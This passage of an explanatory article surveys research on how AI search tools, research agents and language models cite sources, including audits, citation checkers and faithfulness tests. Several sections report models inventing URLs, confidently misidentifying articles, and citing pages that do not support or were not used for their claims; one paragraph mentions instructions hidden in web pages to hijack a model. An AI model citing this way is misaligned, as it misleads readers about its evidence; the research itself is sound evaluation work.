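Soon after the feature launched, Chuang and colleagues independently tested it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LongBench-Cite. The feature had the highest average F1 of the systems they compared.

| System | F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, prompted | 19.7 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.6 | 220 |
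| LongCite, 8 billion parameters | 72.0 | 85 |
| The same model with SelfCite | 79.1 | 95 |
| Citations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.3 | 89 |

The researchers didn't prompt Claude 3.5 Sonnet to cite without the feature, so it's unclear how much of this result came from the feature and how much from the model. They also had to split the Chinese documents into sentences themselves, because the feature had split them so badly that it cited about 800 tokens at a time.

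Claude's precision was much higher than its recall. On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, 94.1% of its citations were relevant, but its recall was 61.9%. A user who opened a citation in one of these answers would nearly always find something relevant to the statement, but often not enough to confirm all of it. These scores are for a model from October 2024, and the feature now works with much newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5 had the same weakness when it quoted clinical guidelines without this feature.

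## Links in AI search and deep research reports

Developers who use Anthropic's Citations feature give Claude the documents to cite, while search assistants such as Perplexity and ChatGPT's web search have to find their sources on the open web. Deep research agents also search the web, but they may read hundreds of pages and then write a long report with links throughout. A reader who wanted to check everything would have to open every link.

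### How a research agent produces a cited report

A research agent is a language model that works in a loop with a search engine and software for downloading web pages:

1. The model writes a search query as a tool call. The search engine returns addresses, usually with a title and a short extract for each.
2. The model picks some of the addresses. Software downloads those pages and places their text, or part of it, in the model's input.
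3. The model either searches again, often using names or terms from the pages it has just received, or stops.
4. The model writes the report and puts a link after a claim or a group of claims.

Designers can have the model write a pointer that software turns into a URL, as in the Citations feature. Otherwise, the model writes the URL itself, token by token. News sites often build URLs from the date and headline, so a model can write a plausible URL for a page that doesn't exist.

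Suppose the health official's agent reports that Ashgrove's vaccination rate reached 80% after the clinic introduced evening appointments, and adds a link.

- **Dead page:** The link leads to an error message, because the model invented the address or the health authority has moved the page.
- **Wrong page:** The link opens the authority's homepage, or the report for an earlier winter.
- **Right page without the claim:** The link opens the right report, which gives the figure of 80% but doesn't mention evening appointments.

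The official spots an error message immediately and the wrong report soon after opening it. The missing appointments take longest, because she has to read all sixty pages to be sure the report doesn't mention them. Searching for "evening" isn't enough, since the report might call them "after-hours clinics".

A page can also support a claim and still be a poor source. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for what the reader intends to do. The last depends on factors such as the type of study, its date and the people it covered. According to the article, an ordinary list of citations often shows only whether a source exists, and not always reliably. Most audits of web citations test whether sources exist or support the claims, but don't assess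 their quality.

### The first audit of AI search engines

Liu, Zhang and Liang defined citation recall and precision for a 2023 audit of four services, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They paid people to compare the services' answers with the linked pages. Average recall was 51.5%, so the links fully supported only about half of the sentences. Average precision was 74.5%, so about one link in four didn't support its sentence.

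The services differed widely from one another. YouChat's recall was 11.1%, while Perplexity's was 68.7%. Bing Chat had the best precision, at 89.5%, but its recall was only 58.7%. Its users could mostly rely on the links it gave, but many sentences lacked enough evidence. Services with better citations also tended to be rated less useful, partly because they stayed closer to the wording of their sources.

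### Finding an article from its own words

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether search tools could find a page from an excerpt of its text. It published the results that March in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

The researchers copied one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers. They chose only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article among its first three results. They then gave each excerpt to eight tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and URL, making 1,600 queries in all.

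The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity's free version was wrong 37% of the time and xAI's Grok 3 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined. Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined less often.

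Links in 154 of Grok 3's 200 answers led to error pages, sometimes even when it had identified the article correctly. More than half of Gemini's answers also had invented or broken links. Grok 2 tended to link to a newspaper's homepage rather than to the article. DeepSeek credited the wrong source in 115 of 200 cases.

The tools sometimes linked to a copy of the article on a site such as Yahoo News. Perplexity Pro did this for three of the ten *Texas Tribune* articles, although Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. The publisher loses credit and visitors when this happens, but a reader who only wants to check a claim can use an accurate copy as well as the original.

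Several publishers did not allow the tools' crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) on their sites, so a tool might have had no legitimate way to read some of the articles, though it could still have declined to answer. Columbia Journalism Review also notes that each tool received each excerpt only once and that people rarely use search tools this way. The test measures how often the tools invented an address when they couldn't find one, not how often their links support the claims in an ordinary answer.

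### Medical answers and their sources

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, published in *Nature Communications* in April 2025, tested whether cited sources support models' answers. Its method, SourceCheckup, prompts a model with a medical question and a request for sources, splits the answer into statements, and downloads the cited pages. A model judge then checks whether the pages support each statement. The researchers applied it to seven models and 800 questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

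GPT-4o with web search was one of the better models. Its links did not support about 30% of its individual statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Access to real web pages therefore didn't eliminate unsupported statements, though it makes dead links much less likely.

An earlier version of the work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), found that the researchers' judge agreed with three physicians 88% of the time. That is good enough to show that the problem is large, but an error rate of around 12% could easily reverse the ranking of two models with close scores.

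### Right answers, wrong pages and the news

By February 2026, chatbots had become much better at finding recent news. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected BBC articles in six languages every day for two weeks and used Gemini 3 Flash to turn them into 2,100 multiple-choice questions. They put each question to six chatbots with web search on and asked for sources.

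| Chatbot | Correct answers | Answers with at least one link |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% |

Web search contributed most to accuracy, which fell by 31 to 46 percentage points without it. The multiple-choice format also helped. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy dropped from 86.9% to about 71%.

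A chatbot that cites more often is not necessarily more accurate. GPT-5 gave a link in nearly every answer and came fifth of six in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited least often and came third. The correlation between the rankings for citation frequency and accuracy was 0.31, where 1 means identical order, but six chatbots are too few to rule out a stronger or weaker relationship. Suzgun and colleagues counted the links and recorded which sites they led to, but did not test whether the linked pages supported the answers.

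Their analysis of 1,497 wrong answers nevertheless reveals a problem that checking whether sources support the answers would miss. Three model judges sorted the errors by cause. In 39% of cases, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material. In another 33%, it had answered from a page on the right subject but with different details. Only 3% came from misreading the correct page. All three judges agreed on just over half of the errors, so these shares are approximate.

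One question, for example, was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but chatbots found English shipping pages that gave 10% to 12% and answered from those. If a chatbot linked to one of these pages, an auditor who compared the page with the answer would find nothing wrong. The figures may also differ because they cover different periods or groups of sailors. In that case the page is accurate but doesn't quite match the reader's question, and she can notice this only by comparing the page with her question as well as with the answer.

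Such substitutions were common in Hindi, where accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. Answers to Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more than any other site, and a reader who knows only Hindi would have trouble checking those links.

Gemini's links pointed to redirect addresses, which take readers to the right page when they click but don't show beforehand which site it is on. The researchers' software couldn't follow these redirects, which makes it harder for outside auditors to check thousands of Gemini's citations automatically.

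### Working links without the facts

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether the linked sources in research reports support the reports' claims. The researchers, from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, gave fourteen models the same web search tools and asked them for reports with links. The questions came from two existing collections, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp.

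A program that follows fixed rules extracts the links from each report and pairs them with sentences. If several sentences precede a link and have none of their own, the program assigns the link to all of them. Each pair then goes through three checks:

1. **Link Works:** software tries to open the page. Error messages, paywalls and timeouts count as failures.
2. **Relevant Content:** a model judges whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence.
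3. **Fact Check:** a model judges whether the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. If the page contradicts them or omits them, or the judge is unsure, the citation fails.

Despite its name, the Fact Check measures support and not truth. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
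| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Nearly every GPT-5.4 link opened a page, and 93.7% of the pages were on the right topic, but fewer than half supported the sentence that cited them. A reader who clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would probably think the report was well sourced. Dead links were far rarer than in the Tow Center's test. The comparison is loose, though, because these models only had to cite pages their search tool had found, while the Tow Center's tools had to find a particular article.

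Open models often failed to produce a report with citations that could be checked. OSS-120B produced a report with usable citations for 40% of the questions, Llama 4 Maverick for 30% and Pixtral Large for 17%. The closed models did so for 83% to 100%.

Onweller and colleagues list 130 research questions, but they may have tested each model on only 30, because success rates such as 83.3%, 96.7% and 16.7% are possible with 30 questions and not with 130. They adjusted the Fact Check after reviewing between 50 and 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but the gap of about 30 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 is harder to attribute to these limitations.

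A model's rank in this test is also weak evidence of how well it cites in other settings. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of fully supported claims when models quoted from clinical guidelines, but it came last among the closed models here. In the guideline task, it received the relevant sections and only had to choose a passage. A research agent has to find the pages, keep track of which fact came from which page, and link each fact to the right URL.

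### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 different tool-call limits to test whether agents cite better when they read more. The table shows the share of citations that passed the Fact Check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
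| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 61.9 percentage points between the lowest and highest limits, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 22.1. The average of the two is 42 points, which the paper reports as a drop of "approximately 42%". That average describes neither model well, because GPT-5.4 lost more than three-quarters of its starting score and Claude Opus 4.6 just over a quarter. At every limit, at least 92% of the links worked and led to relevant pages.

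The researchers attribute the fall to information overload. An agent with a hundred pages in its input has more chances to attach a fact to the wrong page or merge facts from two pages. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. After two tool calls, an agent has little information and may write only a few basic claims taken straight from a page. After 150, it can write many specific claims that are harder to support. The share of claims that are supported could then fall while the number of supported claims rises, and a reader might still prefer the longer report.

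The figures for two tool calls, 80.0% and 78.6%, are also uncertain, because the paper doesn't give the number of citations at each limit and they could come from as few as 5 and 14 citations. Most of GPT-5.4's decline came in two steps, from 2 to 10 calls and from 100 to 150, with little change in between. In the main test, where the closed models made between 73 and 211 calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than any of its scores here with a limit of 10 or more. So its score evidently depends on more than the number of calls. Claude Opus 4.6's steadier decline is better evidence that long searches make citations worse, at least for these two models.

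### Why the rates don't line up

These audits measured different things, so the 74.5% precision of 2023 and the 39% to 77% of 2026 do not establish a trend.

| Audit | Questions | What it counts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang | General search queries | Sentences and citations | People |
| Columbia Journalism Review | Excerpts from news articles | Identified articles | People |
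| SourceCheckup | Medical questions | Statements and whole answers | A model |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Same-day news | Multiple-choice answers | Software with an answer key |
| Onweller and colleagues | Research tasks | Pairs of one sentence and one link | A model |

The unit alone can change the result. An answer in which nine of ten statements have support scores 90% if the auditor counts statements, and zero if she counts whole answers. SourceCheckup's two figures for GPT-4o with web search, 30% of statements and nearly half of answers, describe the same output. (If unsupported statements occurred at random, only 17% of answers with five statements would have full support, because 0.7 multiplied by itself five times is 0.17. So either the answers were short or the failures were concentrated in some of them.)

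Results also depend on how a study pairs links with sentences. Liu, Zhang and Liang counted both citations in their cycling example as good because the two pages together supported the sentence. The PwC researchers compare the whole sentence with each page separately, so both citations would probably fail. Their program also treats a link at the end of a paragraph as the citation for every uncited sentence before it, even if the agent added the link only for the last one.

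Some published failure rates combine largely unrelated problems. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which four chatbots' answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error. The 90% figure doesn't measure how often the links were unreliable.

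The result depends on the judge, even when the answers, unit and definition are the same. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had five automatic judges assess answers about scientific papers. (The title refers to faithfulness, but the paper measures support.) The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the judge.

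The judges also disagreed about which citations were bad. On one sample of 300 cited sentences, a small model called AttrScore rejected 13 and GPT-4o rejected 20, but the published agreement figures imply that both rejected only five of the same sentences. A third judge, DeBERTa-NLI, rejected 53, largely because it was stricter. It accepted only 25% of the supported claims in a set that people had already labelled, so many of its 53 rejections were probably false alarms.

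The measured unsupported rate also depends on how much of the source the judge receives. Goo and colleagues warn that giving it only the opening section makes the rate appear several times higher. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, for their relevance check. If the Fact Check had used the same limit, it would have failed some claims whose evidence appears further down the page.

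### A checker that works before the reader does

A system could run such a judge on its own report and deal with bad citations before anyone reads it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes validating and correcting each claim in a medical answer separately. Goo and colleagues built a checker for answers about scientific papers. It leaves the sentences alone and works only on the citations:

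1. **Verify.** AttrScore compares each sentence with the passage it cites and gives a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the passage is to support it. If the passage is long, AttrScore reads it in overlapping sections, so that support anywhere in the passage counts.
2. **Re-attribute.** If the score is too low, the software looks for a better passage among the others that the model received. AttrScore checks the best candidate, and if it passes, the software moves the citation to it.
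3. **Flag.** If the candidate fails too, the software marks the citation as unverified and leaves the sentence in place for a person to review.

In one example, an answer claims that certain attacks reveal leaks of sensitive information. The cited passage states only that developers train word embeddings (numerical representations of words) on data that may be sensitive. The checker moved the citation to a passage about an attack that measures how much information a model leaks. In another example, an answer claims that a model may need further training after unsupervised fine-tuning. The cited passage compares fine-tuning with retrieval. No passage mentions further training, so the checker flagged the citation.

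AttrScore is a lenient judge. On 802 claims with human labels, it accepted 94% of the supported claims, but at its usual setting it also accepted about half of the unsupported ones. After adjusting three judges to catch the same share of bad citations, Goo and colleagues considered them about equally good at separating supported claims from unsupported ones. They chose AttrScore because it is small enough to run on one graphics processor.

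### Choosing how many bad citations to catch

The operator decides what score is too low by a method called split conformal calibration. People first label a set of unsupported citations, and the checker scores them. The software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks one as the threshold:

position of the threshold = (number of labelled citations + 1) × target catch rate, rounded up

With 99 labelled citations and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score, and the checker flags every citation that scores at or below it. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same kind of material, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among the other 99, so the checker has at least a 90% chance of flagging it. This holds even if the judge is bad, but a bad judge also gives low scores to many good citations, which people then have to review.

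Goo and colleagues calibrated the checker on 1,375 unsupported pairs, which they made by matching claims with other passages from the same research paper. They set the threshold at a score of 0.42 to catch 90% of such pairs, and the checker caught 90% when tested on similar ones. It flagged about 3% of the citations from OpenScholar and 6% of those from PaperQA2, two systems that answer questions from scientific papers. In a PaperQA2 report with 200 citations, a person would have about 12 to review.

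Those unsupported pairs were easy to detect because many of the passages had little to do with the claim. In real reports, a bad citation often leads to a passage on the right topic. When the researchers applied the same threshold to 71 unsupported claims with on-topic passages, the checker caught only 37%. Raising the threshold to 0.83 restored the catch rate to 90%, but the checker then flagged 92 of 200 citations in real answers (46%), too many to save a reviewer much work.

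The researchers consider these 71 claims close to the worst case because many of the passages contradict the claim. They expect real errors to fall between the two sets. They recommend labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the system in use and then recalibrating. An operator would do better to sample from all the citations, because the flagged ones don't include the errors the checker missed.

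### Finding a better passage

In the second step, the checker searches with BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the claim, giving more weight to rare words. In a test with 1,375 claims whose supporting passages people had marked, BM25 ranked the right passage first 69% of the time. The better version of Google's open model Gemma 4 did so 76% of the time, and random choice would have done so 3% of the time.

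BM25 does badly when the claim paraphrases the source. On the quarter of claims that shared the fewest words with their supporting passages, it found the right passage 30% of the time, compared with 53% for Gemma 4. It also can't distinguish a passage that supports a claim from one that contradicts it, because both use the same vocabulary. The checker therefore uses AttrScore for the final decision, though AttrScore also sometimes accepts passages that contradict the claim.

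Goo and colleagues found that for most of the genuinely unsupported claims in real answers, none of the retrieved passages supported them. In those cases, the checker can only warn the reader. An agent would have to search again or delete the claim to do more.

In the tests, the model had already received the passages, which came from research papers. A checker for web reports would also have to download each page and handle paywalls, changed pages and invented addresses. Like the audits, it tests only whether a source supports a claim. The researchers also applied AttrScore to 843 yes-or-no medical questions about studies' conclusions, and its verdicts agreed with the correct answers hardly better than chance (kappa 0.02).

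A moved citation may also be unfaithful, because the checker chose the passage after the model had written the sentence.

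## Whether models use the sources they cite

Even a citation that a model writes itself can be unfaithful. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model may recall a fact from training and then cite a retrieved document that agrees with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. The answer reads the same whether or not the model used the document, so to find out, researchers have to change the documents and run the model again, or examine its internals.

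### Removing the cited passage

The removal test compares how likely the model is to give the same answer with and without the cited passage:

drop = log P(answer | question, all passages) − log P(answer | question, all passages except the cited one)

The researchers keep the answer fixed and recalculate only its probability. They use logarithms because the probability of a long answer is the product of many token probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. A large drop in probability means that the answer depended on the passage.

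Suppose a system says the invented museum opened in 1913 and cites the museum's history page. The table shows three possibilities, using natural logarithms.

| Situation | Probability with all passages | Probability without the history page | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the history page gives the date | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 |
| The model also learned the date in training | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| A guidebook passage also gives the date | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

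In the guidebook case, removing only the guidebook passage also changes nothing, because the history page remains. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.05, a drop of 2.89. A researcher who removed one passage at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although the model needed one of them.

Training causes the same difficulty, because the model can learn the fact in training and nobody can then remove it. The drop of 0.06 shows that the model could have answered without the history page, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the page.

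Passages with different facts can interact too. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, used questions that require combining facts from several passages, and found that removing two supporting passages together did far more harm than removing either one alone. But researchers can't test every combination of passages, because even ten passages have 1,024 combinations.

### Estimating the effect of every sentence

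Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the effects from a small number of random removals:

1. The software makes 32 versions of the documents. Each sentence has a 50% chance of staying in each version.
2. For each version, it calculates the probability p of the model's original statement and converts it to log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
3. It fits a formula that predicts these results by adding up a weight for each sentence present. The fitting method, LASSO, favours formulas in which most weights are zero.
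4. The sentences with the highest weights are the ones that the statement depended on most.

In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence document, and ContextCite traced the answer mainly to two of those sentences. ContextCite needs only 32 versions of a document, each with some sentences removed, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, however long the document is.

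The researchers tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with two small models. They removed the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured the drop. With 32 versions, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, which included removing one sentence at a time and choosing sentences similar in meaning to the statement.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect ContextCite to do worse when many sentences contain the same information. In the museum example, about a quarter of the versions would lack both the history page's sentence and the guidebook's, so ContextCite would detect that the pair matters. But because its formula can only add weights, it would give each sentence roughly half of the effect and wrongly predict that removing only one would make a difference. The researchers suggest holding back a few versions to test the formula's predictions.

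ContextCite can also miss a source when one statement follows from another. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may get no source because the model can infer the age from the first. The 32 extra runs also take a lot of compute, though a user can limit them to the answers she doubts.

### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model cites documents just because they contain the right words. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents, and gave it five Wikipedia passages for each question from Natural Questions. They then took phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added each one to the end of a different document, and ran the model again.

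When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document for it 12% of the time if the document was a random one, 57% if the model had earlier judged the document relevant but had not cited it, and 55% if the model had earlier cited the document for something else.

The 57% counts citations of documents that the researchers had altered and is not a share of ordinary citations, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it says that "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness. A document on the right subject may also be reasonable to cite once it contains the phrase. The 12% is better evidence of careless citing, since two or three words at the end of an unrelated page do not support an answer. Even then, the model could have taken its answer from the genuine source and cited the altered document as well.

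### Changing the fact in the source

A more direct test is to put a false fact in the documents and see whether the model repeats it or gives the original. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with six open models and 800 factual questions. When an answer contained a value, usually a date, that was also in the retrieved passages, the researchers used software to replace it with a false one throughout the passages, then asked the question again. If the new answer gave the false value, it came from the passages, and if it gave the original value, it came from memory. The researchers excluded most answers that gave both values or neither. Because the software changed every copy, the model couldn't get the original value from another passage.

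The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 13.3% for the largest, with 14 billion. It was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The share also depended on how far the false date was from the original:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

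So the test partly measures how often a model rejects an implausible page, and a real page would rarely be wrong by a century.

The four models with at least 3 billion parameters included a citation in 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as in their answers from the passages. The presence of a citation therefore did not indicate whether an answer came from memory or the passages.

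Automatic support checks did no better than chance at detecting answers the model gave from memory, even though the cited passages had been altered and no longer contained the model's date. A careful reader would have noticed the mismatch, and a better checker should have too. Abbas and colleagues argue that such checks can't detect answers from memory, because the model cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That argument holds for unaltered pages, where the remembered and printed dates are the same, but not for the altered pages in this experiment.

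Removing one passage at a time was also a weak detector, scoring between 0.54 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing the probability of the disputed value with and without the passages scored 0.79 on average, which Abbas and colleagues still consider too inaccurate to act on. They note that this comparison measures what the model had in memory, not what it used.

In about a quarter of the cases, Qwen2.5 14B gave both the altered value and the one it had learned in training, and flagged the source as apparently wrong. These answers were more helpful because a reader who sees both dates knows what to look up.

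### What triggers a citation inside a model

In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (June 2026), Van Dort and Heuss of the University of Amsterdam looked for the components that determine whether a model adds a citation. They ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on each of a set of short factual questions, once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. The prompt told the model to add "[1]" only after information from the document, so after "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" the model had to choose between an opening bracket and a full stop.

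The researchers copied internal values from one run into the other, one location at a time, a method called activation patching. They measured how much each copy changed the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop:

score = (preference after copying − preference with the unrelated document) ÷ (preference with the relevant document − preference with the unrelated document)

If the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the unrelated one, and a copy raises −4 to −2, the score is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%.

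No single component controlled whether the model cited the document. The first layer processes the word "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries the result forward to the same word in the question. Copying the internal values at that second "Uganda" from one run to the other could restore or prevent the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. In layers 10 to 20, many attention heads (components that move information between words) each contribute a little. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but copying in a single head's values from the relevant run typically restored only 10% to 30%. Later components combine these signals at the end of the answer.

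A 20% increase in the strength of the components that favour citing restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. A 40% decrease in the strength of the components necessary for citing removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On 6,808 harder questions that need several documents, strengthening the same components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%, but nearly all the answers still lacked correct citations.

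Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names between the document and the question, and that it may decide whether to cite separately from producing the answer. The experiment can't settle either point. The unrelated documents were about other subjects, so matching names was enough for the task. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't name the capital. The researchers also didn't map the components that produce the answer. On the harder questions, strengthening the citing components raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, which suggests that citing and answering overlap.

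### Stated evidence and traced evidence

Checking a citation to a video or audio recording takes longer than checking a quote because the user has to play the clip. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the video and audio evidence that models cite with the evidence that affects their answers.

OmniTrace uses attention, the weights that a model gives to earlier parts of its input when it produces each token. It adds up the weights from the last third of the model's layers for each second of audio or video, each image and each text passage. It does this while the model writes, so it needs no extra runs of the model.

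The researchers tested the traced evidence by replacing it with silence, black frames or blank text and recalculating the probability of the original response. They then subtracted the drop caused by hiding the same number of random items. With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the remaining drop in log-probability per token was 0.016 for video, 0.077 for audio and 0.351 for documents. A drop of 0.351 makes a typical token about 30% less likely. The effect for video is small partly because neighbouring seconds show much the same thing, as the museum's two passages did.

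The researchers then asked the model to cite its evidence after each sentence and compared the cited items with an equal number of traced ones.

| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Video | Audio | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a valid citation | 31% | 38% | 82% |
| Effect of hiding traced evidence, compared with cited evidence | about equal | 3.1 times as large | 1.7 times as large |
| Cited evidence: agreement with human labels (F1) | 0.10 | no labels | 0.22 |
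| Traced evidence: agreement with human labels (F1) | 0.20 | no labels | 0.48 |

Some of the audio citations were not based on the recording. Of the 120 responses that gave a time span, 32 repeated the example in the instructions. Asking for citations also lowered the model's accuracy on video questions from 72.3% to 55.3%.

Two other models cited more often, and hiding the audio they cited again had less effect than hiding the traced audio. But for MiniCPM-o 4.5, hiding the cited video and document evidence had more effect than hiding the traced evidence. This is partly because OmniTrace works badly on this model's documents, capturing only about a quarter of the effect found by hiding one item at a time. Yan and colleagues greatly improved OmniTrace by adjusting the weights for MiniCPM-o, but they first had to run removal tests on that model.

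The evidence a model depends on also differs from the evidence a person would choose. For Qwen2.5-Omni's documents, hiding the items that ContextCite ranked highest did slightly more damage than hiding those that OmniTrace ranked highest. But ContextCite agreed less with human labels, scoring 0.74 compared with 0.83 for OmniTrace, where 0.5 is chance.

### When support is enough

Someone who wants to know when the museum opened may only need a citation that supports the answer. She can read the museum's history page herself, and it is evidence for 1913 regardless of how the model produced its answer. To test faithfulness, she would have to rerun the model or examine its internals, and the result would still be uncertain. Fok and Weld's argument about verification suggests the same, and GopherCite's developers did not promise faithfulness. A faithful citation could even be less useful to her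 if the passage the model depended on is less clear than another one.

This argument assumes that readers can judge whether a source supports a claim. Wallat and colleagues doubt that they always can in law and medicine, where documents are complex and a biased reading may be hard to notice. A citation that the model added after reaching its answer then makes the answer seem to have the document's authority when it doesn't. Van Dort and Heuss worry most about people who rely on AI systems because they lack the expertise to assess the sources.

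Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a removal test can also identify a passage that a model misread. Suppose that a model reports Ashgrove's 640 registered patients in the clinic table as eligible patients. A search for supporting text finds nothing, because no source contains that claim, but a removal test can identify the table as the source of the error. Removal tests can also find instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page to change the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the hidden text first in 85% to 99% of successful attacks, depending on the attack and the model.

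Checking support therefore suits short factual claims with a quote that someone will read. Faithfulness matters more to developers looking for the cause of an error, and to organizations deciding whether a system can answer from their documents without a person checking every answer. If a hospital revises a dose in its guidelines, the system must give the new dose, not one it learned in training.

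An organization can test this without access to the model's internals. The health authority could change Ashgrove's vaccinated patients from 412 to 362 in a copy of its report and ask the model for the clinic's vaccination rate. If the model uses the report, its answer should fall from 80% to about 70%. The authority would have to change every sentence that gives the old number or rate. Abbas and colleagues at first forgot to edit the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the share of answers that seemed to come from memory.

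## Programs that compute the answer

Using sources faithfully isn't enough when the answer is a number that none of them contains. The system has to calculate that number, and a language model may get the arithmetic wrong. Since 2022, researchers have had models write such calculations as programs, like the short one for the two clinics, and have other software run them.

### How models learned to call tools

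In early 2022, Google's LaMDA could send sums to a calculator, but it had learned to use its tools from many human-made examples. That May, *TALM* (Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel, 2022) showed that a model could generate most of the examples itself.

TALM handles a tool call as ordinary text. To average three test scores, 85, 88 and 95, the model writes `Divide(Add(85, Add(88, 95)), 3)`, followed by a marker that requests a result. Software detects the marker, runs the formula and adds 89.3333 to the text. The model then reads the result and writes its answer, 89.33.

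For maths, the researchers started with about 2,000 examples of such calls and a much larger set of word problems with known answers. They repeated three steps:

1. They trained the model on the examples of tool calls.
2. The model attempted each problem up to 600 times, writing a call and then an answer.
3. Software added an attempt to the examples if its answer matched the known one.

The models' scores kept rising over three rounds of training. Asked how long a car takes to travel 2,450 miles at 535 miles per hour, a model without the tool answered 8.5 hours, while TALM correctly answered 4.58. But the software checked only the final answer when choosing training examples, so it would also have kept a wrong formula that happened to produce the right number.

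TALM's method requires questions with known answers. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, removed that requirement by using ordinary web pages. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a few examples for each of five tools and had it insert tool calls wherever they might help. In the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", for instance, a useful place for `Calculator(400 / 1400)` is just before "29%". Software ran every call and kept it only if the result made the next few words easier to predict:

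keep the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

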